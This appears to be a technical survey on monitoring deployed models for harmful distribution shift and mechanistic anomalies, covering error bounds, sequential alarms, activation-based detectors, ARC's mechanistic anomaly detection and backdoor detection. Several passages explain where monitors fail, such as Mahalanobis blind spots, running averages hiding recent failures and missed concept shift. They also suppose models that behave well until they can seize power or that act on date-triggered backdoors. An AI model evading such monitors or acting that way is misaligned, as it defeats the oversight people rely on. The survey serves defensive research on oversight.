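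Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, explain why such bounds are usually useless in practice. The bounds must hold for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, although developers have deployed only one, and for the worst possible labels. If a linear classifier can perfectly separate the reference features from the deployment features, the divergence reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound allows an error of 100%. Computing the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is also often intractable, because it requires a search over all pairs of classifiers.

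Their alternative keeps the deployed model $f$ fixed and searches for a single opponent, which they call the critic. The disagreement discrepancy between $f$ and a critic $h'$ is

$$\Delta(f,h') = \epsilon_Q(f,h') - \epsilon_P(f,h').$$

If the critic always gave the correct answer, this would be exactly the rise in the model's error. The correct answers are unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to agree with $f$ on the reference data and disagree with it on the deployment data as much as possible. They then assume that the true rise in error is no larger than the discrepancy this critic achieves. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

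$$R_Q(f) \leq \hat{R}_P(f) + \hat{\Delta}(f,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P + 4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}},$$

where the hats mark estimates from $n_P$ reference and $n_Q$ deployment inputs. The last term allows for sampling error. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.01$, it adds 11 percentage points, and with 10,000 it adds 3.

The best critic of the spam filter never marks anything as spam. It disagrees with the filter on 60% of reference messages and 78% of deployment messages, so the bound is 20% + (78% − 60%) = 38%, ignoring sampling error. This is much better than 80%, and it holds under both explanations of the data.

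It fails if spammers and legitimate senders swap habits, so that 30% of spam and 90% of legitimate mail contain links. Half of the messages are still spam and 60% still contain a link, so no critic finds any change and the bound stays at 20%. The filter's true error is now 80%. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by arguing that the correct answers in the real world are not chosen to make a particular model fail. They also cite evidence that a simple classifier on a network's existing features can often do well under shift. The assumption is plausible for photographs of animals, but less so for spam, because spammers choose their messages to defeat the filter.

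Their experiments covered 11 image benchmarks and used linear critics trained on either the network's features or its logits. The table shows the results for networks trained by ordinary methods.

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | Shifts where the true error did not exceed the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
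| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 99% |
| Critic on logits, no allowance for sampling error | 8.3 points | 76% |

Average thresholded confidence gave the closest estimates of error on average, but it underestimated the error on 70% of the shifts. It also underestimated by more as the true error grew, which is when a warning matters most. The critic on logits almost never underestimated the error, but its estimates were further from the true error.

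Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their bound could fail for networks given domain-adversarial training, which deliberately makes a network's features look alike on reference and deployment data. The critic then has few differences to use, even if the network is wrong on the deployment data. For networks trained this way, the bound from logits held on only 75% of shifts.

An alarm based on an upper bound would also go off for many harmless shifts, because a high bound means only that the error could be high. Showing that the error has risen requires a lower bound on it.

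### Testing the running error with delayed labels

Labels that are missing at first often arrive later. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital learns whether a patient recovered. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use such labels to build an alarm that compares the model's risk directly with its original level. The alarm can use labels that arrive one at a time or in delayed batches.

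The alarm monitors the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses since deployment began:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\big[L(x_i, f(x_i))\big]$$

The null hypothesis, which the alarm tries to reject, is that $\bar{R}_t \leq R_P(f) + \epsilon$ at every time $t$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the developers compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the reference risk from labeled examples that they kept out of training.
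2. As deployment labels arrive, they update a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the running risk.
3. The alarm goes off when $L_t > U + \epsilon$.

In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at 5 points and used 1,000 held-out examples, which put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured error. A model with a measured error of 20% would then set off the alarm once the lower confidence bound on its running error passed about 27.5%.

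Each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the lower bound has to be valid at all times simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. When Podkopaev and Ramdas checked an ordinary bound continuously over 1,000 observations, its false alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10% limit. The rate for a bound designed for continuous use stayed within that limit. Correcting the ordinary bound for repeated testing also controls false alarms, but it delays detection of a real change.

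If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most $\delta$, however long the monitor runs. This is stronger than a guarantee on the average time to a false alarm. The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift, so it would detect the swap of habits that the critic missed. The losses must have a known maximum and the observations must be independent, but the deployment distribution can keep changing.

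Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the alarm, with a tolerance of 10 points, on handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or covered with a zigzag line. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the small network they used, although to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the three changes. In another test, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the loss was 1 if the set left out the correct label. Of three levels of fog in the photographs, only the heaviest consistently set off the alarm.

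They also compared their alarm with conformal test martingales, an earlier method that uses labels to test whether the data still come from one fixed distribution. The earlier method responded similarly to slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless. Its evidence of a change could also fade as the new conditions became normal, because the method didn't compare performance with a fixed standard.

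The running average has its own weakness, because a long good record hides a recent failure. Suppose a model's error is 10% on its first 10,000 labeled inputs and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running error does not pass 15% until another 3,333 inputs have arrived, and allowing for sampling error delays the alarm further. If the problem ends after 2,000 inputs, the null hypothesis stays true throughout, so by the test's definition there should be no alarm.

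A possible remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The later tests don't include the good early record, so they react faster. However, this weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ steps before a false alarm.

Averaging over all inputs can also hide harm to a small group. If a model goes from 10% error to 100% on a group that makes up 1% of its inputs, the overall error rises by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers who care about that group would need to test it separately and wait longer for enough labels.

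### Replacing labels with estimated errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this test for systems that receive no deployment labels. They train a second model, the error estimator $\hat{r}(x)$, to predict the first model's error from the input. They use the estimator only to separate inputs with high errors from those with low errors, which is easier than predicting the size of each error. Putting the estimated errors into the earlier test in place of the true ones works poorly if the estimates are inaccurate.

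The method uses labeled reference data to choose a level $q$, above which a true error counts as high, and a cutoff $\hat{q}$. It flags an input when the estimated error $\hat{r}(x)$ exceeds $\hat{q}$. The chosen pair catches the largest share of high errors while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags. In deployment, the method counts the flagged inputs. The null hypothesis is that the running share of high errors never exceeds its reference level by more than the tolerance.

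Suppose, for example, that 10% of reference inputs have high errors. The estimator flags 8% of reference inputs, of which 6.5 percentage points are correct flags and 1.5 are false. In deployment it flags 14%. If false flags still make up at most 1.5% of all inputs, at least 12.5% of deployment inputs have high errors. This exceeds the reference rate of 10%, so the alarm goes off once there is enough data to rule out chance. Amoukou and colleagues also propose a more sensitive version, which they used in their main experiments. It compares the 12.5% with the 6.5% of reference inputs that were correctly flagged.

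The probability of ever raising a false alarm is still at most $\delta$, but only if false flags do not become more common in deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in about half of the shifts they tested, and that the violations were mostly small, often less than 1% of all inputs. They argue that a large violation would require a shift aimed at the rare inputs that look difficult but are not.

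Small violations can occur under less specific conditions. In the example, if the same proportion of flags are false in deployment as in the reference, false flags rise from 1.5% to 2.6% of inputs because there are more flags. The true share of high errors is then at least 11.4%, so the alarm is still right, but by a smaller margin than the calculation suggests.

The main experiments used four datasets, on house prices, bicycle rentals, loans and health. Amoukou and colleagues left out part of the training data, for example most of the records above the median for some feature, and brought similar records back during deployment. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. In each case,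 a shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so these figures measure how much was lost by not having labels.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, counting a shift as harmful if it raised the model's error, a standard that did not depend on the detector. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, typically about 430 inputs after the shift, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. Directly averaging the estimates detected only 1% of harmful shifts. Because the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is still working well.

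Like other monitors that use only the inputs, this one would miss a concept shift such as the swap of habits in the spam example. The same shift that harms the model can also make the estimator unreliable, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Watching models disagree

A monitor can track epistemic uncertainty instead of training a model to predict errors. Epistemic uncertainty here is the disagreement between models that all fit the reference data. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic model uses this idea, as does Detectron, an earlier alarm that trains a new classifier on each batch of deployment data. Both need access to the reference data during monitoring, which may be impractical or break privacy rules.

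Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method that doesn't need it, called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). The deployed network ends in a layer that gives a probability distribution over its logits instead of a single set. Sampling from this distribution produces variants of the model's predictions at little cost. The method has three stages:

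1. **Train.** Developers train the network and its final layer together on labeled data. The model's official prediction $\bar{y}$ is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They draw many batches of $m$ held-out reference inputs. For each batch they sample $K$ sets of predictions and record the largest rate of disagreement with the official ones:
$$\phi = \max_{k \leq K} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\big]$$
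3. **Deploy.** They compute $\phi$ in the same way for each batch of unlabeled deployment inputs. The alarm goes off if it is among the top $\alpha$ of the values from calibration.

In practice, the null hypothesis is that the deployment batch produces no more disagreement than a reference batch would. With $\alpha = 0.10$, about one in ten unshifted batches triggers a false alarm.

Variants that differ only in the last layer mostly agree with each other. To increase the variety, Nguyen and colleagues soften the class probabilities and draw each label at random from them. Much of the disagreement then just reflects low confidence. If the softened probability of the official class is 70%, a random draw will disagree with it 30% of the time. D3M is therefore closer to a monitor of average confidence than its name suggests.

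The table compares D3M and Detectron by the share of batches from harmful shifts that each detected. The shifts were a change of hospital for heart-disease records and tissue slides, and a newly collected set of photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Harmful shift | D3M, 10 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 38% | 24% | 69% | 82% |
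| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% | 37% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

Detecting a fall in accuracy with 50 unlabeled inputs is impressive, but the results varied a lot between runs. On the heart-disease records, the standard deviation at 50 inputs was 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest larger batches for users who want more certainty.

In another test, D3M monitored a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52. When older patients were added in deployment, its accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

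Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized two-class version of D3M that searches all the models that fit the reference data instead of sampling a few. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed model more on deployment inputs than on the reference data, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If the largest disagreement is greater in deployment, the idealized monitor detects the shift given enough inputs. The guarantees do not cover concept shift.

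A harmful shift can fall outside both cases. If a model is poorly trained, many alternative models can fit the reference data about as well and already disagree with its predictions on that data. The largest disagreement may then be no greater in deployment, even though some particular alternative disagrees more than before. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this situation the detection rate is only of the order of the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. Their remedy is to train a more accurate model.

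The guarantee against false alarms is also limited to shifts that cause no extra disagreement, so it does not cover every harmless shift. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement implies more error, but no real shift can satisfy it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the two distributions, plus twice the model's error. The total variation distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the distributions, and disagreement is one such event, so disagreement can rise by at most that distance.

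Amoukou and colleagues describe a simple case in which disagreement between models is misleading. A perfect classifier separates two groups of points, and the data then move to one side. A second classifier fits the old data equally well but divides the new data differently, so the two disagree even though the first still makes no errors. When they ran Detectron on health data, it detected 96% of harmful shifts from 2,000 inputs, but 61% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 40%, and 2% of its alarms were false. On batches of 100 inputs taken before any shift, Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 trials.

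### Correcting predicted labels with a few real ones

A small number of true labels can remove the need for most of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the null hypothesis and the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas but estimates the risk in a different way. At each step, the monitor receives $n$ inputs with true labels $y$ and a larger number $N$ without them. Another model supplies a predicted label $\tilde{y}$ for every input. Writing $\ell$ for the loss against a given label, the estimated risk at that step is

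$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j\big)}_{\text{unlabeled inputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - \eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde{y}_i\big)\Big]}_{\text{correction from true labels}}$$

The number $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on predicted labels. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the deployed model disagrees with the predicted labels on 18% of the unlabeled inputs. On the labeled inputs, it disagrees with the predicted labels 20% of the time and with the true labels 25% of the time. The predicted labels therefore understate the error by 5 points on the labeled inputs, and adding those points to 18% gives a corrected estimate of 23%.

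The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the predicted labels are. Good predicted labels also make the estimate vary less than an estimate from true labels alone, which allows a tighter lower bound and an earlier alarm. If the predicted labels are useless, $\eta$ should be close to zero, which leaves the ordinary estimate from true labels. The monitor adjusts $\eta$ using only data from earlier steps, because choosing it from the current data could bias the estimate.

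The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, with no assumption about the type of shift or the quality of the predicted labels. The deployed model can supply the predicted labels, since the true labels correct its mistakes. The method needs at least one true label at every step. With $\eta = 1$, a single estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, which widens the confidence bound. Predicted labels therefore speed up the alarm only if they reduce the variance enough to compensate.

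In the main experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabeled inputs, and $\delta$ was a generous 0.25, meaning that up to one monitor in four could raise a false alarm at some point. On photographs with gradually increasing noise, the running error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm during the test.

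The language-model test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from several public benchmarks. Harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the running error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predicted labels and step 530 without them. More accurate predicted labels led to earlier alarms. In a comparison of labeling models, the alarm came on average at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. The improvement was useful but modest, and the monitor still needed hundreds of true labels.

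A further test monitored a compressed version of MedGemma-4B, a language model specialized for medicine. The test began with medical questions and gradually mixed in questions from another field. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supplied the predicted labels. The alarm again came earlier than with true labels alone. The test shows that the labeling model need not be specialized for medicine. However, the shift was a change of subject, which is easier to detect than a change in the recommended treatment for a disease. After a change in treatment, the predicted labels could all be out of date, and only the true labels would reveal the error.

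This monitor also tracks the running risk, so it can miss a failure that is brief or that follows a long good record, as can the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The paper on this monitor says that the aim is to detect persistent degradation, and cites other methods for detecting a momentary rise in risk.

Both tests also depend on which inputs receive true labels. The guarantee applies to all traffic only if the labeled inputs are a representative sample of it. If a hospital checks only the predictions that its doctors dispute, the labeled cases will contain more errors than the rest, and the alarm may go off without any shift. A bank has the opposite problem, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its model starts rejecting reliable borrowers, those errors never enter the average.

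## Anomaly detection on a language model's activations

Even without labels from deployment, developers can check whether a model processes a new input the way it processes inputs they already trust. They start with a trusted set, a collection of examples on which they know the model behaves acceptably. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trusted set through the model and record the activations at one or more layers.
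2. Fit a description of those activations, such as their mean and covariance at each layer.
3. Record the activations for each new input and measure how far they are from the description.
4. Combine the scores from the different layers and raise an alarm if the result crosses a threshold.

The distance is often the Mahalanobis distance, here measured from a single center because prompts don't come sorted into classes. Another choice is the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around the new point and around its nearest trusted points. A third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features. The score is the number of features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.

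### What the distance measures

The activations at a layer are a function $h(x;\theta)$ of both the input $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$. A large distance from the reference activations can therefore come from an unusual input, unusual processing or both. Fine-tuning can also change the distance for the same input. The distance is relative to the model, and it doesn't establish whether the input came from the reference distribution or whether the model's behavior is preserved.

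The AI research group EleutherAI observed two of these effects in one model. It had fine-tuned the model to say whether a city's population exceeds a given number, answering correctly for some named characters and using a faulty rule for others. The trusted set contained only easy questions with correct answers. In a middle layer, activations varied most along a direction that separated the faulty rule from correct answering. The direction with the second-most variation separated easy questions from hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city.

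A distance combines the deviations in the two directions into one number. Suppose the faulty rule moves the activations by 4 standard deviations in the first direction, and a hard question moves them by 5 in the second. The squared distance rises by 16 for an easy question answered by the faulty rule and by 25 for a hard question answered correctly, so the monitor ranks the harmless case as more anomalous.

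Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two general reasons to expect simple outlier detection to work poorly. First, it treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's output much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance does not correct for this. Second, it can miss an anomaly that is not a linear function of the activations. Neyman's example of a feature that might matter is the product of three activations.

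A monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance could miss such a feature. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and their product is always +1 on the trusted set, with the four possible combinations equally common. Each activation then averages 0, and no two are correlated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 3 for all eight combinations, including the four whose product is −1, so the monitor cannot detect when the product changes.

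### Outputs that arise for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, proposed defining anomalies by their cause. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, 2022) treats an output as anomalous if it arises for a different reason than outputs on the trusted set do. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally but does not reveal in its outputs.

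The standard example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In the trusted set, the cameras often show the diamond staying in place, always because it really does stay there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, but a robber may have tampered with the cameras or swapped the diamond for a fake between two frames of video.

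A diamond appears on camera as a precise pattern of millions of pixels, consistent over time and from several angles, so the pattern is very unlikely to appear by chance. Something in the model's computation must explain why it predicts this pattern so often. On the trusted set, the explanation might be that the model represents a stable object that reflects light into the cameras. If a robber has swapped the diamond, the model predicts the same image, but that explanation no longer applies.

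More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. It varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ on the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary on the trusted set. A complete explanation would ideally follow from the model's weights and the distribution of inputs, without any appeal to what the model was trained to do.

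The behavior-relative definitions miss the swapped diamond because the model correctly predicts that the cameras will show a diamond. It makes the same prediction on the trusted set, so comparing outputs shows no change. The new definition is closer to the model-relative ones because it depends on the model's internal processing. But it concerns what produced the output, whereas a distance only measures how unusual the activations are.

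A model can process an unfamiliar input in the normal way. In an interview by Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the example of a model that learns to add numbers and then receives larger ones than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, nothing is anomalous, although a monitor that defines shift by the training data might well flag the numbers.

A language model can also process a familiar-looking input abnormally. Suppose it writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. Usually this happens because the model lacks the right answer. In another story, the model may have the right answer available but represent the character as ignorant or dishonest. The question and the wrong answer could be identical in both stories. ARC suggests using such pairs to test anomaly detectors, since a working detector should be able to distinguish the two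 causes.

### Is every new input an anomaly?

The definition is only useful if most harmless inputs count as normal. Filan raised the case of an AI journalist that has to report on a short-lived coup in Russia, though nothing like it occurred in training. A monitor that flags the event may stop the model from doing its job, but one that lets all new events through may also let through a harmful response.

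Xu replied that a model copes with new events by reusing general forms of reasoning. The journalist can still watch, describe and write, so an alarm should go off only if the model switches to another mode, such as making the story up. Filan was skeptical because "the same reasoning" can be described at many levels. A person who learns chess still reasons as before, in some general sense. Described that generally, a model that behaves well until it can seize power is also following one strategy throughout.

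Xu's answer to the second example depends on what the explanation has to include. Suppose a model checks the date every day and misbehaves from day 50 onward, while training covers only the first 40 days. An explanation of its good behavior in training must include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do. But a monitor that flags every such change will also flag a model trained in 2023 when it first encounters the year 2024.

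False alarms are easier to control if the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Xu argued that developers with a million clean examples can flag every mechanism they haven't seen, because any mechanism much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared already. This keeps false alarms rare only if there aren't too many rare mechanisms. If a billion harmless mechanisms were equally common, a million examples would reveal at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new input would set off an alarm.

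ARC's proposed test has a similar weakness. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, which account for shares $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of the trusted set, and developers believe that bad reasons make up less than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total. They call a set of reasons $S$ "plausibly good" if it covers nearly everything:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \geq (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

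They then search for a plausibly good set that fails to explain the new case. If one exists, they treat the case as suspicious.

For example, suppose that in 95% of the trusted set nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 4.99% a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01% someone tampered with the cameras. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out tampering, so the test accepts the guard and flags tampering. It would also flag an ingenious new defense, because a plausibly good set can leave out a defense that never occurred in the trusted set.

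ARC considers this the more serious problem and offers several replies. If the aim is to catch deception, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. The most ambitious reply is to allow the diamond to be safe for any reason but require it to appear on camera for the normal reason.

ARC's sketch of how to do this uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the training examples, and each sensor detects it in half of the examples. If the readings were independent, both sensors would detect it in 25% of examples. They both detect it in about 50%, because the diamond itself causes both readings. Any good explanation of the training data must include this common cause.

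On a new input, the monitor searches for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately but explains as little as possible of why the readings agree. If a new defense saved the diamond, the explanation has to include the defense to account for either reading. The diamond's presence then also explains the agreement, so the monitor raises no alarm. If someone tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include the two acts of tampering as unrelated events, which leaves the agreement unexplained and sets off the alarm.

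A special case called safe distillation avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a trusted model $T$ that is too slow to use, perhaps because it reasons at length, so they train a faster model $U$ to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any input on which $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would give. The definition also applies to new inputs, since $T$ determines the right response to them. This is a behavior-relative definition with $T$ as the reference version.

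The monitor still has to detect the disagreement without running $T$. One approach is to look for parts of $U$ that do the same job as parts of $T$, but there may be none. For example, $T$ could choose chess moves by searching through every possible continuation, while $U$ is a neural network that picks a strong move in one pass. They may often choose the same move, but no part of the network obviously corresponds to a step of the search.

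All these proposals need a precise account of what an explanation is, and none exists yet. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ARC's subsequent move to a different framework for estimating a network's behavior from its weights. In a more recent overview of ARC's work, one of its researchers lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says ARC has mostly set it aside for now. According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, though many at ARC remain optimistic.

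### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Researchers can run experiments without a formal definition if they build models that have two known ways of answering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

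The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of questions in each dataset. The test set contained both Alice's and Bob's answers to the hardest quarter. A good detector had to flag Bob's answers without flagging Alice's just because the questions were harder.

An earlier version of the experiment used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by recognizing whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 names for each character, with four of Alice's in the trusted set and different ones in the test set. They compared the two versions using Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance. The extra names didn't improve detection on any dataset except modular addition, and often made it much worse.

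They tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector was fitted only to the trusted set and scored each test example separately. In the offline setting, it could also use the whole test set, without labels showing which examples were Bob's. The best offline detector rescaled the activations so that the trusted data varied equally in every direction, then found the direction in which the test data varied most. Its score combined distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance.

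The table gives this detector's AUROC on each task.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Squaring | 1.000 | not reported |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.571 | 0.814 |
| Population of a city | 0.538 | 1.000 |
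| Science questions | 0.386 | 0.637 |
| **Average** | **0.791** | **0.936** |

The detector's results varied widely around these averages. It was perfect on arithmetic with both models, but on population questions it was perfect with Mistral and close to chance with Llama. Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little unusual behavior to detect. Without those three tasks, the detector's average with Llama is about 0.90. Llama had learned Bob's rule for population questions, however, so weak training doesn't explain the poor result there.

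The science questions show how an unrelated shift can mislead a detector. The dataset happened to be divided so that the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. With Llama, the detector tended to rate Alice's answers as stranger than Bob's.

Detection also worked on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer. Both would reject the statement 12 + 14 = 50, for example. A test that looks only at the answers could do no better than chance at telling which rule the model used on these questions. The detector's average AUROC on them was 0.806 with Llama and 0.926 with Mistral, compared with 0.766 and 0.964 where the two characters disagreed. The activations therefore contain information about how the model is operating that is missing from its answers.

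This information may not be about the reasoning itself. Bob's prompts still contain different names from Alice's, and fine-tuning taught the models which names belong together. Mistral never properly learned to answer differently for Bob in modular addition, yet the detector separated the two characters perfectly. The detector was probably responding to the model's representation of the character, whether or not that affected the answer. Such a signal could be useful as an early warning, but it is weaker than evidence that an answer arose for a different reason.

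The online setting is closer to monitoring that has to catch the first failure. The best online detectors averaged 0.852 with Mistral and 0.762 with Llama. EleutherAI notes that the offline task may be easier because Bob always uses one strategy, so a detector gets many examples of the same anomaly. If a deployed model could misbehave in many ways, each might appear only once.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a method that considers how much activations affect the model's answer. Attribution patching estimates how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would change if the activity of part of the network were replaced by its average. With Mistral, the best detector based on these estimates averaged 0.850, almost the same as the 0.846 of the local outlier factor on plain activations. But the two methods could succeed on different tasks. On the sentence task, the attribution-based detector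 reached 0.957, while the local outlier factor was near chance at 0.513. A simple combination of the two kinds of information did not improve the average.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. The study used simple tasks and only two models. Results were worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to tell whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

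### Asking the trusted set to explain an output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different method to measure whether two inputs share a mechanism. They make many small changes to the model's weights and observe how each one affects its outputs. If the model uses the same parts of the network to process both inputs, the same changes should disrupt its outputs on both.

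For example, an image classifier may recognize airplanes by their wings but also contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it output "airplane" whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. A small change to the weights that detect wings affects the classifier's outputs on all ordinary airplane photographs together. It has much less effect on the output for a photograph that the classifier labels "airplane" because of the checkerboard.

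The method works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights and take hundreds or thousands of small, partly random steps that stay close to them and keep the loss on clean data low.
2. At each step, record the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. Since the new input has no label, measure its loss against the model's original output.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses rise and fall together with those of the trusted examples.

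In the simplest version, the anomaly score is the average correlation with a minus sign, so that stranger inputs score higher:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;\theta_t),\; \ell(x,\hat{y};\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's original output on $x$. If no trusted example's losses change together with those of the new input, the trusted set cannot explain the output. Another version, for image classifiers, averages within each class and uses the best-matching class, because a normal image of an airplane needs to resemble only other images of airplanes.

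Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should work for backdoors. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact must depend mostly on weight changes that have little effect on ordinary predictions. They checked this in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For each input, they calculated the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight affects the loss. It took 208 directions in the space of weights to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, and 1,605 for images with the backdoor pattern. The argument applies less clearly to an anomaly that shares most of its computation with normal behavior.

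The main test used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, with 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor type. The best version of the method that judges each image separately scored an average of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method. These figures are Defense Effectiveness Ratings rather than AUROCs. The rating is

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2},$$

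where $\Delta_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the reduction in the backdoor's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the loss of accuracy on clean images. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the backdoor's success from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 89% scores 0.93.

For each detection method, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison fair, but developers could not choose a threshold this way without knowing which images contained the backdoor pattern. The advantage also depended on how much of the training data contained the pattern. The 0.93 comes from models trained with the pattern in 5% of the data. At 0.1%, the best version averaged 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59, so neither was much better than no defense.

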